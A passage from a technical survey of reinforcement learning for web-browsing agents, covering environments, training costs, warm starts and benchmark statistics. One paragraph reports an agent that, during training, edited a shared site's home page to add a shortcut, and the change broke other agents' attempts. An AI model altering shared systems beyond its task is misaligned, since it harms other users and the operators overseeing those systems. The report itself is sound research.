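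Yang and colleagues therefore built OpenWebRL to separate the agent's failures from the browser's. Each of its 80 to 100 simultaneous browsers runs in its own sandbox with one CPU and 4 GiB of memory, so a crash or a leftover cookie affects only one attempt. The system retries failed page loads and allows 45 seconds for each browser step and ten minutes for each attempt. It also records why each attempt ended, so it can exclude technical failures from the update. If a website blocks all five attempts in a group, their rewards are equal, so dynamic sampling discards the group.

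Blocking is harder to fix than a crash, because websites try to stop the kind of repeated automated traffic that a training run sends. Bai and colleagues saw the share of blocked attempts rise during training. They used GPT-4o to recognise blocked pages and stopped sending the agent to those sites. This keeps the training going, but the agent gets less practice on the best-protected sites.

Access remains a problem after training. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failures of their finished agent and attributed 51 to blocked access or other problems with the environment. Another 27 came from faulty reasoning or losing track of the task's conditions, 13 from misreading the page or clicking in the wrong place, and 9 from problems with the task or the judge. Better training could prevent some of these failures, but it can't stop websites from blocking automated visitors. The agent did learn to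 notice obstacles. A keyword search found that the share of steps in which its reasoning mentioned obstacles such as CAPTCHAs or denied access rose from 14.2% to 23.7% during training.

An agent exploring a live website might also buy something, change an account or submit a form, and the researchers may be unable to undo it. Ding and colleagues cite this danger, along with the cost and slowness of live browsing, as reasons to avoid training on live websites. Lu and colleagues did no large-scale experiments on live sites because of company legal restrictions, which they attribute to the sites' terms of service.

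### A model that simulates web pages

In DynaWeb, Ding and colleagues replace the website with a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on recorded browsing. The model reads the current page's accessibility tree and the agent's action, describes what would change, and applies the change to produce the next page. They trained it to predict changes because most of a page usually stays the same, and a model trained to reproduce whole pages mostly learns to copy.

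The agent was a Llama-3.1-8B model that other researchers had already trained on demonstrations. Each simulated attempt began at a random point in a recorded attempt and lasted at most five steps. A model then judged whether the agent had completed the task. The update was similar to GRPO's, but it clipped a single probability ratio for the whole attempt, averaged over its tokens, instead of each token's ratio separately.

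| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| Simulator used only to look ahead | 22.4% | 25.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 38.7% |

WebRL's better-known score of 42.4% comes from WebArena-Lite, so it isn't comparable with these scores. The look-ahead agent used a simulator at test time to predict the results of several actions before choosing one. Training on simulated pages worked better than planning with them.

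Attempts of four or five simulated steps gave the best results. Longer ones did worse, probably because the simulator's errors had more chances to occur. When an action changed only part of a page, the simulator predicted the change correctly 97% of the time. But about 36% of actions led to a completely different page, and the simulator got 12% of those entirely wrong, which is roughly one badly wrong page every 23 steps. If these errors were independent, 80% of five-step attempts would avoid them, but only 52% of 15-step attempts would. The true figures are probably lower, because after the first step the simulator works from its own predictions.

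DynaWeb depends heavily on real data. Agents trained only on simulated attempts tended to do worse than the imitation baseline. Mixing in about 40% real recordings improved results substantially, and adding more helped little. The simulator also needed its own training, since the score on WebArena fell to 20.9% when the team used GPT-oss-120b without fine-tuning. The method seems best suited to getting more out of existing recordings. It may not save computing time, because a 120-billion-parameter model has to generate every page, and Ding and colleagues don't compare its computing time with that of real browsers.

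### Websites rebuilt by a coding agent

Another way to avoid live websites is to rebuild them as working software. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of real sites and had it write the pages, the server code, a database and scripts to reset everything. GPT-5.2 then tested each copy in a browser and fixed the faults it found. Building a website and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, so all 149 sites cost about $540, almost the same as using GPT-4.1 as the judge in one OpenWebRL run.

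Since the researchers control the database, a program can check the agent's answers. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. A short program runs the same search directly on the database to confirm that the task is possible and get the correct answer. Chae and colleagues generated 7,400 tasks this way.

The copies have faults, though. Graduate students inspected 30 examples and found that about 90% of the features they tried worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. They judged 90% of the tasks possible and 76% of the automatic checks correct. The sample was small, but 76% is no better than the accuracy of many judge models used on live sites. Most of the wrong checks came from database resets that filled the site with different random data. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the checking programs fixes these errors.

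Chae and colleagues collected attempts on 97 of the copied sites and trained agents to imitate the successful ones. On WebArena-Lite, whose websites were not among those copied, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. Scores generally rose with the number of training sites. These results suggest that practice on imperfect copies transfers to other websites, but the researchers leave reinforcement learning on the copies to future work.

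| Training environment | Can attempts start from the same state? | Usual source of rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted sites | Yes, if each attempt has its own copy | Hand-written checks | Few websites |
| Live sites | No | Judge model | Blocking, constant change, real consequences |
| Simulated pages | Yes | Judge model | Errors build up within a few steps |
| Recreated sites | Yes, if resets work properly | Generated programs | Faulty features and checks |

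Training on live websites has the most practical problems, but it is also the best-supported approach for agents meant to work on many different sites. Recreated sites are probably the most promising alternative because they are cheap and allow long attempts without a judge model.

### What the model keeps in view

In all of these environments, the history grows with every step. If a page takes up 4,000 tokens, ten pages take up 40,000, which exceeds WebAgent-R1's limit of 16,384. Its harness therefore replaces each old page with the words "Simplified html".

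OpenWebRL drops every screenshot except the latest but keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning and a line of text feedback for each action. The harness writes this feedback by comparing the browser before and after the action. The feedback can show which button a click landed on, that a scroll didn't move the page, or that a field contains "New York, NY" when the agent typed something else.

Yang and colleagues tested these choices by training versions of the agent with a limit of 15 steps:

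| Version | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setup, 15 steps | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Two screenshots | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No text feedback | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Removing the earlier reasoning lowered scores on the three benchmarks by 14.6, 23.7 and 8.6 points. Removing the text feedback lowered them by 5.2, 8.0 and 6.6 points. Adding a second screenshot had no clear benefit and raised the training time from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours.

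The model probably uses its earlier reasoning as notes, but the experiment may overstate how much those notes matter. All versions began from the same warm-started model, which had learned to act with its earlier reasoning in view. Removing that reasoning took away information and also put the model in an unfamiliar situation. After reinforcement learning, the version without it scored below the warm-started model's 60.2% on WebVoyager and 47.0% on Online-Mind2Web. A fairer test would also remove the earlier reasoning from the warm start.

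In WebGym, Bai and colleagues made the notes explicit by having the model list, at each step, facts to remember, the parts of the task it has finished, and what it intends to do next. Before training, the agent scored slightly lower with the notes than with the ordinary prompt (26.2% against 27.4%), but after training it scored higher with them (34.5% against 31.5%), apparently because the model had to learn what was worth writing down. Similarly, the share of steps in which OpenWebRL's agent summarised its earlier attempts and findings rose from 14.5% to 21.4%.

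### How long an attempt should be

A step limit that is too low makes some tasks impossible, while a high one lets a weak agent spend most of its time wandering. OpenWebRL trained for 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps and then for 50 rounds with a limit of 30. Yang and colleagues compared this with fixed limits:

| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
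| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| 30 only | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15 only | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 10 only | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The two-stage schedule did best on all three benchmarks, but only its lead on WebVoyager is large enough to take seriously. On DeepShop, it completed one more task than the 15-step or 30-step version. Some of its lead over the 15-step version may also come from 50 extra rounds of training. The evidence against a 10-step limit is stronger, since that limit lowered scores by about 6 points on each of the two benchmarks with longer tasks.

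Short attempts make sense early in training because they take less time and, under OpenWebRL's loss, a short failed attempt discourages fewer harmless actions than a long one. WebGym's results also favour tighter limits. Its best run allowed 10 steps for easy tasks, 20 for medium ones and 30 for hard ones, and it beat a run with limits of 15, 30 and 45 even on the hard tasks.

At test time, a higher step limit usually helps. Wei and colleagues found that allowing more steps improved prompted models, cloned models and models trained with reinforcement learning, probably because the agent had time to back out of mistakes. The benefit can be small when the limit is already high. OpenWebRL's 8B agent averaged 68.7% over the three benchmarks with 30 steps and 69.2% with 50.

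*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) argues that a web agent often gains more from taking more actions, which lets it explore, backtrack and change its plan, than from reasoning longer before each action. Prompting a model to interact more improved its results even without training. The paper's training method, TTI (test-time interaction), trains Google's Gemma 3 12B with online reinforcement learning, using a curriculum that lengthens the attempts as the agent improves. OpenWebRL's switch from 15 to 30 steps is a simpler version of the same idea.

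Allowing more turns doesn't necessarily make attempts longer. In WebAgent-R1, the number of turns rose early in training, as the agent became more active, and then fell as it found more direct ways to complete tasks.

### What a training run costs

The main stage of OpenWebRL's training took about 300 GPU-hours on NVIDIA B200s, or about a day and a half on eight GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, that costs $1,500, and the GPT-4.1 judge adds about $500. The browsers also need up to 100 CPUs and 400 GiB of memory. The 30-step stage and the failed experiments before a successful run cost extra.

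WEBSERV's training used considerably more. Each update used 200 attempts and took about 12 minutes on 64 H200 GPUs, so the 99 updates for its 4B model took around 1,270 GPU-hours for 19,800 attempts. Its attempts averaged 77,000 tokens, which may explain part of the difference, and the two kinds of GPU are not equally fast. Only four CPU machines ran the websites and browsers for all 64 GPUs, so most of the hardware ran the model.

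Smaller setups can work too. Wei and colleagues trained WebAgent-R1 on a single machine with eight A100s, an older type of GPU. They don't report how long training took, but many university groups have access to a machine like that.

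## How much imitation should come first, and when reinforcement learning adds nothing

A warm start of behaviour cloning gives GRPO more successes to learn from. But demonstrations cost money, and cloning may teach the model behaviours that are hard to change later. Researchers have therefore tried no warm start, a short one and a longer one.

### Starting without demonstrations

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on WebArena tasks using reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Its success rate on WebArena-Lite started at 6.1% and ended slightly lower. They think the untrained model's incomplete commands made rewards too rare. When they first used behavior cloning on demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised the same model's success rate from 20.0% to 33.9%.

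Yang and colleagues got a better result in OpenWebRL when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking from a cold start. The model improved, and its training reward eventually matched that of the warm-started version. But its success rate on Online-Mind2Web stayed about 10 points lower throughout training, and it improved mostly on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks it gained 2.3 points, or roughly two of the 74 tasks, while the warm-started version gained 22.3 points, or about 16.

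The two models' starting abilities probably explain most of the difference. Before any training, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completed 32.0% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, 33.3% in DeepShop and 52.6% in WebVoyager. If every task had a 32% chance of success, all five attempts in a group would fail only 15% of the time, compared with 73% if the chance were 6.1%. OpenWebRL's dynamic sampling also keeps uninformative groups from weakening its updates. On hard tasks, the untrained Qwen3-VL model presumably succeeded least often, so its groups would often have failed entirely, much as Qwen2.5-3B's would.

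The two projects also used different websites, page formats and rewards. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, because they trained the same models in the same way on two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ has small single-page exercises, such as picking a date, that take two to five steps, while WorkArena has office tasks that take three to ten. The table combines their results on new versions of the training tasks with those for Qwen2.5-3B.

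| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WorkArena | 5.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | Slightly lower | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WorkArena | 8.3% | 8.0% | 28.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MiniWoB++ | 29.5% | 43.5% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MiniWoB++ | 32.8% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 65.0% |

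Reinforcement learning without demonstrations worked for models that started at around 30% and failed for those that started below 10%. None of these experiments covers the range in between. Even where it worked, imitation alone did better, and combining the two did best.

### A warm start that taught only the format

Cloning helps reinforcement learning only if it makes the agent succeed more often. In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to complete WebArena tasks from screenshots and to write an instruction for a human user at every step. Before training, only 19% of the model's steps were valid. Cloning raised this to about 97%, but the success rate on the 174 test tasks fell from 8.0% to 6.9% because the model had learned to declare tasks finished too early.

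The team then tried ten configurations of ordinary GRPO, and none produced a lasting gain. When the cloned model attempted each test task six times, all six attempts failed on 86% of the tasks. Most training groups probably also contained only failures, which made them uninformative. Dynamic sampling didn't help either, because it depends on finding tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

Adding another model's successes to the groups did help. GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 407 training tasks twice and solved 139 of them at least once. For those tasks, each group combined six attempts by the agent with one or two successful ones by GPT-5.5. In this version of GRPO, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, with no division by the standard deviation. If all six of the agent's attempts fail and the group includes two by GPT-5.5, the average is 0.25. Each GPT-5.5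 attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, and each failure gets −0.25.

After ten rounds, the agent completed 13.2% of the test tasks. It solved 17 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 6 that it had previously solved. This improvement is unlikely to be chance, although it comes from a single training run. The method barely helped a version that clicked by giving pixel coordinates instead of element numbers (7.5% before, 8.0% after). Part of the gain comes from further imitation, because when the agent's own attempts all fail, the update makes only GPT-5.5's actions more likely.

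### Too much imitation

A better warm start can also leave less for reinforcement learning to add. Wei and colleagues used a strong reasoning model to add long reasoning traces to their demonstrations. Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.5% after cloning these, compared with 20.0% after cloning the ordinary demonstrations. But reinforcement learning then raised its score to only 30.3% with the traces, compared with 33.9% without them. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had learned fixed reasoning patterns and explored less. The final scores differ by only six tasks, which could be chance. The difference in gains, about 10 tasks with the traces and 23 without, is somewhat stronger evidence, but they report only one result for each version.

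Yang and colleagues compared four starting points for OpenWebRL: no demonstrations, one pass over 412 demonstrations, three passes over the same 412, and three passes over about 1,900. All three models trained on demonstrations did better than the one trained without them. The model trained on about 1,900 started relatively strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the one given three passes over 412. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavier imitation makes a model less adaptable.

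However, the larger set of 1,900 demonstrations was also less carefully selected and covered a broader range of tasks. For the set of 412, the team kept only the shortest of the teacher's successful attempts at each task and limited the number of tasks per website. The smaller set may have worked better because its demonstrations were more suitable, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of size. The experiment does show that adding demonstrations can make the final agent worse, but it is weak evidence that about 400 is the right number. The team used about 900 for its own 8B agent.

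### Dividing a compute budget

Vattikonda and colleagues measured how best to divide computing power between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Llama 3.3 70B demonstrated the tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B learned from the successful attempts. The larger teacher uses more computing power per attempt than the student but succeeds more often, and its failed attempts count toward the total. The researchers saved copies of the student at regular intervals during imitation training and started GRPO from each copy.

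Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning early, but not immediately, worked best. The recommended split is about a third of the compute for demonstrations and the rest for reinforcement learning. On MiniWoB++, the combination matched the best score of pure imitation with about 6 exaFLOPs (6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) instead of 11, or 45% less compute. Its best score on tasks absent from training was also higher, 63.3% compared with 56.7% for pure imitation. On new versions of the training tasks, the student scored 67.2%, slightly above its teacher's 63.2%.

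The WorkArena results in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* are less impressive, and the agent mostly got better at tasks it had practised. On new versions of the training tasks, reinforcement learning raised the cloned student from 28.4% to 35.4%. That closed about half of the remaining gap to GPT-4o, which scored 42.1%. The abstract says the method closes 60% of the gap, but these scores suggest less. On tasks absent from training, the student improved only from 26.4% to 28.8%, while GPT-4o scored 55.7%. With standard errors of about 2 points, that improvement could be chance.

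A third is a reasonable starting point, but the best share probably depends on how much larger the teacher is than the student and how often the teacher succeeds. The calculation also counts only the models' arithmetic, not the time spent waiting for browsers. On slow live websites, that waiting would favour demonstrations, because reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than a warm start does.

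The study also found that the best settings for reinforcement learning depend on the warm start. The researchers chose settings at random (the conference abstract mentions 240 training configurations, the full text 1,370), then repeatedly resampled the finished runs to see which settings tended to perform best. A curriculum that favoured partly mastered tasks helped the untrained model but hurt warm-started ones. Error messages after invalid actions also helped only the untrained model, probably because cloning had already removed most such errors. Clipping the updates slowed learning in models with little or no cloning, but could stabilise those with more. A team that copies settings from a project with a different warm start may therefore get poor results and wrongly blame reinforcement learning.

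### A careful study that found no gain

The same six researchers who made MAG also tested whether GRPO improves an agent that is already fairly competent (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*). They used Qwen3-VL-4B on 11 MiniWoB tasks. The cloned model's average success rate was 49.1%, and it solved some of the tasks almost every time and others much less often.

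The researchers trained the model 18 times, varying the learning rate (the size of each update), the KL penalty, the clipping limits, the random seed and the starting model. They tested each version on the same 55 task instances. The best versions solved 29, compared with 27 for the cloned model. When the researchers repeated the most promising configuration with six training seeds, it averaged 49.7%, almost exactly the cloned model's score. Neither a larger 8B model nor a version that read screenshots showed a convincing gain.

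Raising the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ cut the success rate to 33.3%. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, it fell to zero because almost all of the model's output was invalid. A KL penalty prevented the collapse at the highest rate, but the model trained with it got the same result as the cloned model on all 55 instances.

To check that the training code worked, Gan and colleagues applied the same method to ten other MiniWoB tasks. This time the success rate rose 22 points, from 20.0% to 42.0% (95% interval for the gain, 8 to 40 points). Five of the six configurations improved.

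They had chosen these ten tasks for their headroom, which they define as

$$\Delta_{\text{head}} = \text{SR}_{\text{sample}} - \text{SR}_{\text{greedy}}.$$

$\text{SR}_{\text{sample}}$ is the success rate when the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, as it does during training. $\text{SR}_{\text{greedy}}$ is the success rate when it always chooses the most probable next token, as it did in these tests. On a line-drawing task, the cloned model never succeeded with greedy decoding but succeeded 58% of the time with sampling. It could already produce the right actions, so GRPO only had to make them the most probable. On the 11 mastered tasks the gap was negative, with 49% for greedy decoding and 32% to 38% for sampling. Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO can improve an agent only when the gap is positive.

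This is a useful quick check before an expensive training run, and it fits some other results. MolmoWeb-8B, trained only by imitation, scored 7 points higher on WebVoyager with sampling than with greedy decoding, so it looks like a good candidate for reinforcement learning. The cloned model in MAG scored lower with sampling (4.9%) than with greedy decoding (6.9%), and ordinary GRPO failed to improve it.

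The headroom condition is less convincing as a strict rule. At a sampled success rate of 35%, about 97% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures if the tasks were equally difficult, so the model probably had plenty to learn from when training on the mastered tasks. That training may have raised the sampled success rate towards 49%, which a greedy test wouldn't show. A longer run might have gone further, since the configuration with six seeds trained for only 15 rounds. But the same learning rate produced gains of 12 to 18 points on the headroom tasks, so it was high enough to change the model's behaviour.

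Some of the 22-point gain may also come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked tasks on which greedy decoding did poorly, and some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so almost any change to the model would tend to raise them.

Gan and colleagues argue against reinforcement learning only for agents that have largely mastered their tasks, and recommend better demonstrations for those agents. In a pilot with five tasks, imitating an expert raised the untrained model from 50% to 80%, and GRPO added nothing. The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless on small web exercises. Vattikonda and colleagues got a 12-point gain over imitation on 30 MiniWoB++ tasks, which they hadn't chosen for being already mastered, though their scores come from the best runs of a large search.

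### Practising only the difficult steps

Even an agent that often fails can usually do most individual steps, such as opening a menu or clicking on a search box. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits reinforcement learning to the steps where attempts go wrong. It first trains the agent to imitate more than 150,000 step-level examples from GPT-5.1's successful attempts, which is much more imitation than OpenWebRL used.

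To find the difficult steps, a program compares a successful attempt at a task with a failed or needlessly long one. It looks for the last point where the situations were similar but the actions differed, and saves the page along with the action from the successful attempt. This produced about 4,500 examples.

Training on saved pages is offline and needs no browser. The model proposes several actions for each page, and fixed rules score them against the action that succeeded. An exact match scores 1, an essentially correct action 0.7, the right type of action with an important detail wrong 0.3, and anything else 0. A GRPO-style update then makes the better proposals more likely. If all the proposals score about the same, or none is good enough, the system can instead train the model to imitate the successful action. Otherwise, GRPO would reinforce the least bad of several wrong actions.

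The table gives success rates on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, a set of 609 more complex tasks released with Fara-7B. Each rate is the average of three test runs.

| Version | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 51.1% | 36.6% | 23.3% |
| 8B, imitation only | 82.7% | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| 8B, then reinforcement learning on all steps | 84.4% | 60.8% | 53.0% |
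| 8B, then difficult steps, without the cloning fallback | 84.7% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
| 8B, full method | 86.4% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| 32B, imitation only | 86.5% | 66.1% | 51.6% |
| 32B, full method | 87.6% | 68.1% | 59.3% |

The full method added 2.4 to 7.0 points to the 8B agent and 1.2 to 7.7 to the 32B agent. Reinforcement learning on all steps raised the scores only slightly on two benchmarks and lowered the score on the third. As on MiniWoB, practising what the model could already do was of little use.

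Imitation also accounts for much of the final gain. Without the cloning fallback, the 8B agent's improvement on Online-Mind2Web shrinks from 7.0 points to 1.1. So RMSWeb is good evidence for concentrating training on difficult steps, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning itself. RMSWeb's reward also penalises actions that would have worked but differ from the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues consider online reinforcement learning in a real browser the most promising next step.

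RMSWeb and OpenWebRL reached similar scores on Online-Mind2Web in different ways. RMSWeb's 8B agent got to 66.4% mainly by imitating a strong proprietary model. OpenWebRL's 4B agent got to 67.0% with 412 demonstrations and about 54,000 attempts of its own. The two papers used different harnesses and judges, so it is impossible to say which agent is better. But OpenWebRL's agent outscored its teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B, on all three of its benchmarks (67.0% to 63.7% on Online-Mind2Web), so its further gains did not depend on having a better demonstrator.

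### New skill or more reliable skill

Liu and colleagues describe their goal as making the agent do in one attempt what it can already do in three. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than this, and they usually test it by comparing pass@k before and after training.

Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and never on the rest. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@8 is about 49%. If training raises the 40% to 90%, pass@1 more than doubles to 45%, but pass@8 rises only to about 50%. It can't go higher unless the agent starts solving tasks in the other half.

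In mathematics, several studies found that the trained and untrained models' pass@k curves meet when k is large, which suggests that training only made existing skills more reliable. But for agents that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai and Shao, 2026) found that the trained agent's lead grew as k increased. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found a lead that persisted as k increased, on programming, database queries, tool use and a simple grid game.

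The evidence from web agents points the same way but is weaker. OpenWebRL's final agent had a higher pass@k than both the untrained and the cloned model for every k up to 4, and Yang and colleagues report a pass@4 above 90% on all three benchmarks. Judge error may explain some of this, since a judge that accepts 10% of failed attempts has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of four. In MAG, where rules checked most results, pass@6 rose from 14.4% to 21.3%. Gan and colleagues interpret this as new capability, but the agent had also learned from GPT-5.5's successes, so the gain may not have come from reinforcement learning.

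Four or six attempts are also too few to settle the question. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, there is an 89% chance that all six attempts fail and the task looks impossible for it. Training that raises the success rate to 50% would then seem to have taught the model a new skill.

On long tasks, the distinction between improving an agent's existing abilities and giving it new ones becomes less clear. An agent with a 50% chance of choosing a workable action at each of ten steps completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises that chance to 90%, the agent succeeds 35% of the time. It could already take every action required, but it can now often complete a task that it almost always failed before.

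Zhu and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. The trained agent's individual actions were almost as likely under the untrained model as that model's own actions, but whole successful attempts were far more likely under the trained model. The improvement was uneven. When the researchers put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases in the programming task and 42.8% in the grid game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version also completed the programming task more often after such a mistake (38.5% against 22.9% for the untrained version).

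These agents mainly learned to recover from mistakes, which demonstrations rarely teach. Recovery takes extra steps, and the trained agents' advantage shrank or reversed when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns. This may partly explain why GRPO added so little on MiniWoB, where tasks are short. Relying on recovery is also a concern for tasks like buying a ticket, where the agent may be unable to undo a mistake. Zhu and colleagues propose varying the turn limit during training, which improved results across different limits and reduced the decline in the quality of individual actions.

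Reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. During long training runs on WorkArena in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, one agent that had to order hardware through a catalogue edited its home page to add a direct link to the order form. The edit persisted and caused other agents' later attempts to fail. Even after both imitation and reinforcement learning, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's limits and to rewards that were too rare to learn from.

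## What the success rates show

Researchers usually test these agents on WebArena-Lite, where training and testing use the same five self-hosted websites, or on live websites, where a judge model decides whether each attempt succeeded. On both, agents score much higher after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. There is weaker evidence for the common claims that one training method beats another and that small open agents have caught up with proprietary models.

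### Results on WebArena-Lite

Methods on this benchmark usually start from Llama-3.1-8B, which makes them easier to compare. The WebAgent-R1 score comes from Wei and colleagues and the rest from Qi and colleagues.

| Training method | Success rate | Tasks solved out of 165 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 34 | 14–27% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 28.5% | 47 | 22–35% |
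| DigiRL | 30.3% | 50 | 23–37% |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 70 | 35–50% |
| WebAgent-R1 | 44.8% | 74 | 37–52% |

The intervals show how much the choice of test tasks could matter. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.45$ and $n = 165$, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.6 points, in each direction.

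WebAgent-R1 solved four more tasks than WebRL, a lead too small to rank them. Both agents faced the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solved and the other failed can show which is better. In the case most favourable to WebAgent-R1, it solved all 70 tasks that WebRL solved, plus four more. Even then, if the agents were equally good, all four would go to the same agent 12.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^4$). Agents with similar scores usually solve somewhat different sets of tasks, which makes a lead of four even less informative. When Gan and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 on WebArena-Lite with two versions of a prompt, the outcome changed on 34 tasks, but the net gain was six.

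The gains of 36 and 40 tasks over cloning for these two methods are much too large to be chance. WebRL's 20-task lead over DigiRL is probably also real, though most of it seems to come from WebRL's generated tasks. DigiRL and advantage-weighted regression are only three tasks apart. The intervals also don't include the variation in scores from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

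WebRL also improved a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, from 23.0% after cloning to 49.1% in the first version of the paper. The published version gives 47.3%. These two final scores correspond to 81 and 78 tasks, compared with 70 for the 8B model. The 70B model has nearly nine times as many parameters and completed 8 to 11 more tasks, a difference that could be chance.

### Most of the gain came from two websites

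The averages hide large differences between the five sites:

| Website | Cloning, 8B | DigiRL, 8B | WebRL, 8B | WebAgent-R1, 8B | WebRL, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 6.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Shop administration | 20.0% | 37.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| Forum | 36.8% | 57.9% | 63.2% | 47.4% | 78.9% |
| Shop | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.1% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Map | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 23.1% | 40.0% |

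WebRL raised the cloned 8B model's total by 36 tasks, of which 24 were on GitLab and the shop's administration site and only one was on the map. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B followed a similar pattern in WebAgent-R1. After reinforcement learning, it solved 20 more tasks on GitLab and the administration site, six more in the shop, the same number on the map, and three fewer on the forum.

A likely reason is that GitLab and the administration site have fixed menus and forms, so steps that work for one task often work for the next. On the map, success depends more on how the agent words a search and interprets the results. The audit by Gan and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. With written hints about the right procedure, GPT 5.5 completed four more tasks on the administration site but two fewer on the map, where an incomplete hint could send it to the wrong place.

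Individual site scores are too imprecise to support finer comparisons. The forum has only 19 tasks, so WebRL's apparent 16-point lead over WebAgent-R1 there amounts to three tasks. The map scores may not cover the same set of tasks. Judging by the percentages, Qi and colleagues counted 30 map tasks, while Wei and colleagues counted 26.

### Practising on the test websites

WebAgent-R1 was trained on the 647 WebArena tasks that are not in WebArena-Lite. Many of these share a template with a test task. The number is about 390, or roughly 60%, if each of the 165 test tasks has its own template and those templates have an average number of tasks.

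WebRL's agents also practised on the same sites, using instructions that GPT-4o had written. The overlap therefore matters much less when comparing training methods with one another than when comparing trained agents with proprietary models, which had no such practice in these experiments.

This is also a legitimate use of the technology, since a company that wants an agent for its own order system would gladly train it on that system.

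### Were the proprietary models given a fair chance?

Qi and colleagues report that their 8B WebRL agent far outperformed GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 17.6% with what they call a "simple prompt". Their results table also lists two more elaborate systems built on proprietary models: Agent Workflow Memory with GPT-4 at 35.5% and WebPilot with GPT-4o at 37.2%. WebRL's lead is 25 points over GPT-4-Turbo but only about 5 over WebPilot, though the latter comparison is rough because the scores for the two more elaborate systems are for the full WebArena.

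OpenAI's o3, the strongest proprietary model that Wei and colleagues tested, completed 65 tasks, and WebAgent-R1 completed 74. This gap of 5.4 percentage points is about one standard error, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that WebAgent-R1 significantly outperforms o3. The choice of prompt could easily matter more, since an instruction to reason before each action raised o4-mini's score by 21 points.

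More recent results show that a single baseline score can be a poor measure of a model's ability. In the audit by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored between 26.1% and 30.9% on WebArena-Lite. Taken at face value, those scores would make it a much worse web agent than a trained Llama-3.1-8B. But Alibaba's MAI-UI team measured 69.5% for GPT-5.5 on its corrected version of the full WebArena. The tasks and checks differ, but the harness is probably responsible for much of the gap. In the audit's best condition, 32 of the 102 failures came mainly from scrolling up and down without learning anything new, and nine from badly formed commands.

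Untrained models in a good harness have also exceeded the trained agents' scores. On WebArena-Lite, the open GLM-4-32B reached 58.8% and GPT-5 reached 68.7% in Hwang and colleagues' harness. The 2025 result therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that an 8B model trained on particular websites could match plainly prompted proprietary models of that time on those websites. This doesn't make training pointless, because GLM-4-32B is four times the size of Llama-3.1-8B and uses many more model calls per task.

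### Correct work that the rules rejected

WebArena's rule-based checks reject many correct answers. Gan and colleagues had people review the website's state, the screenshots and the final answer for every GPT 5.5 attempt that these checks rejected.

| GPT 5.5 setup | Success according to the rules | Success after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% |
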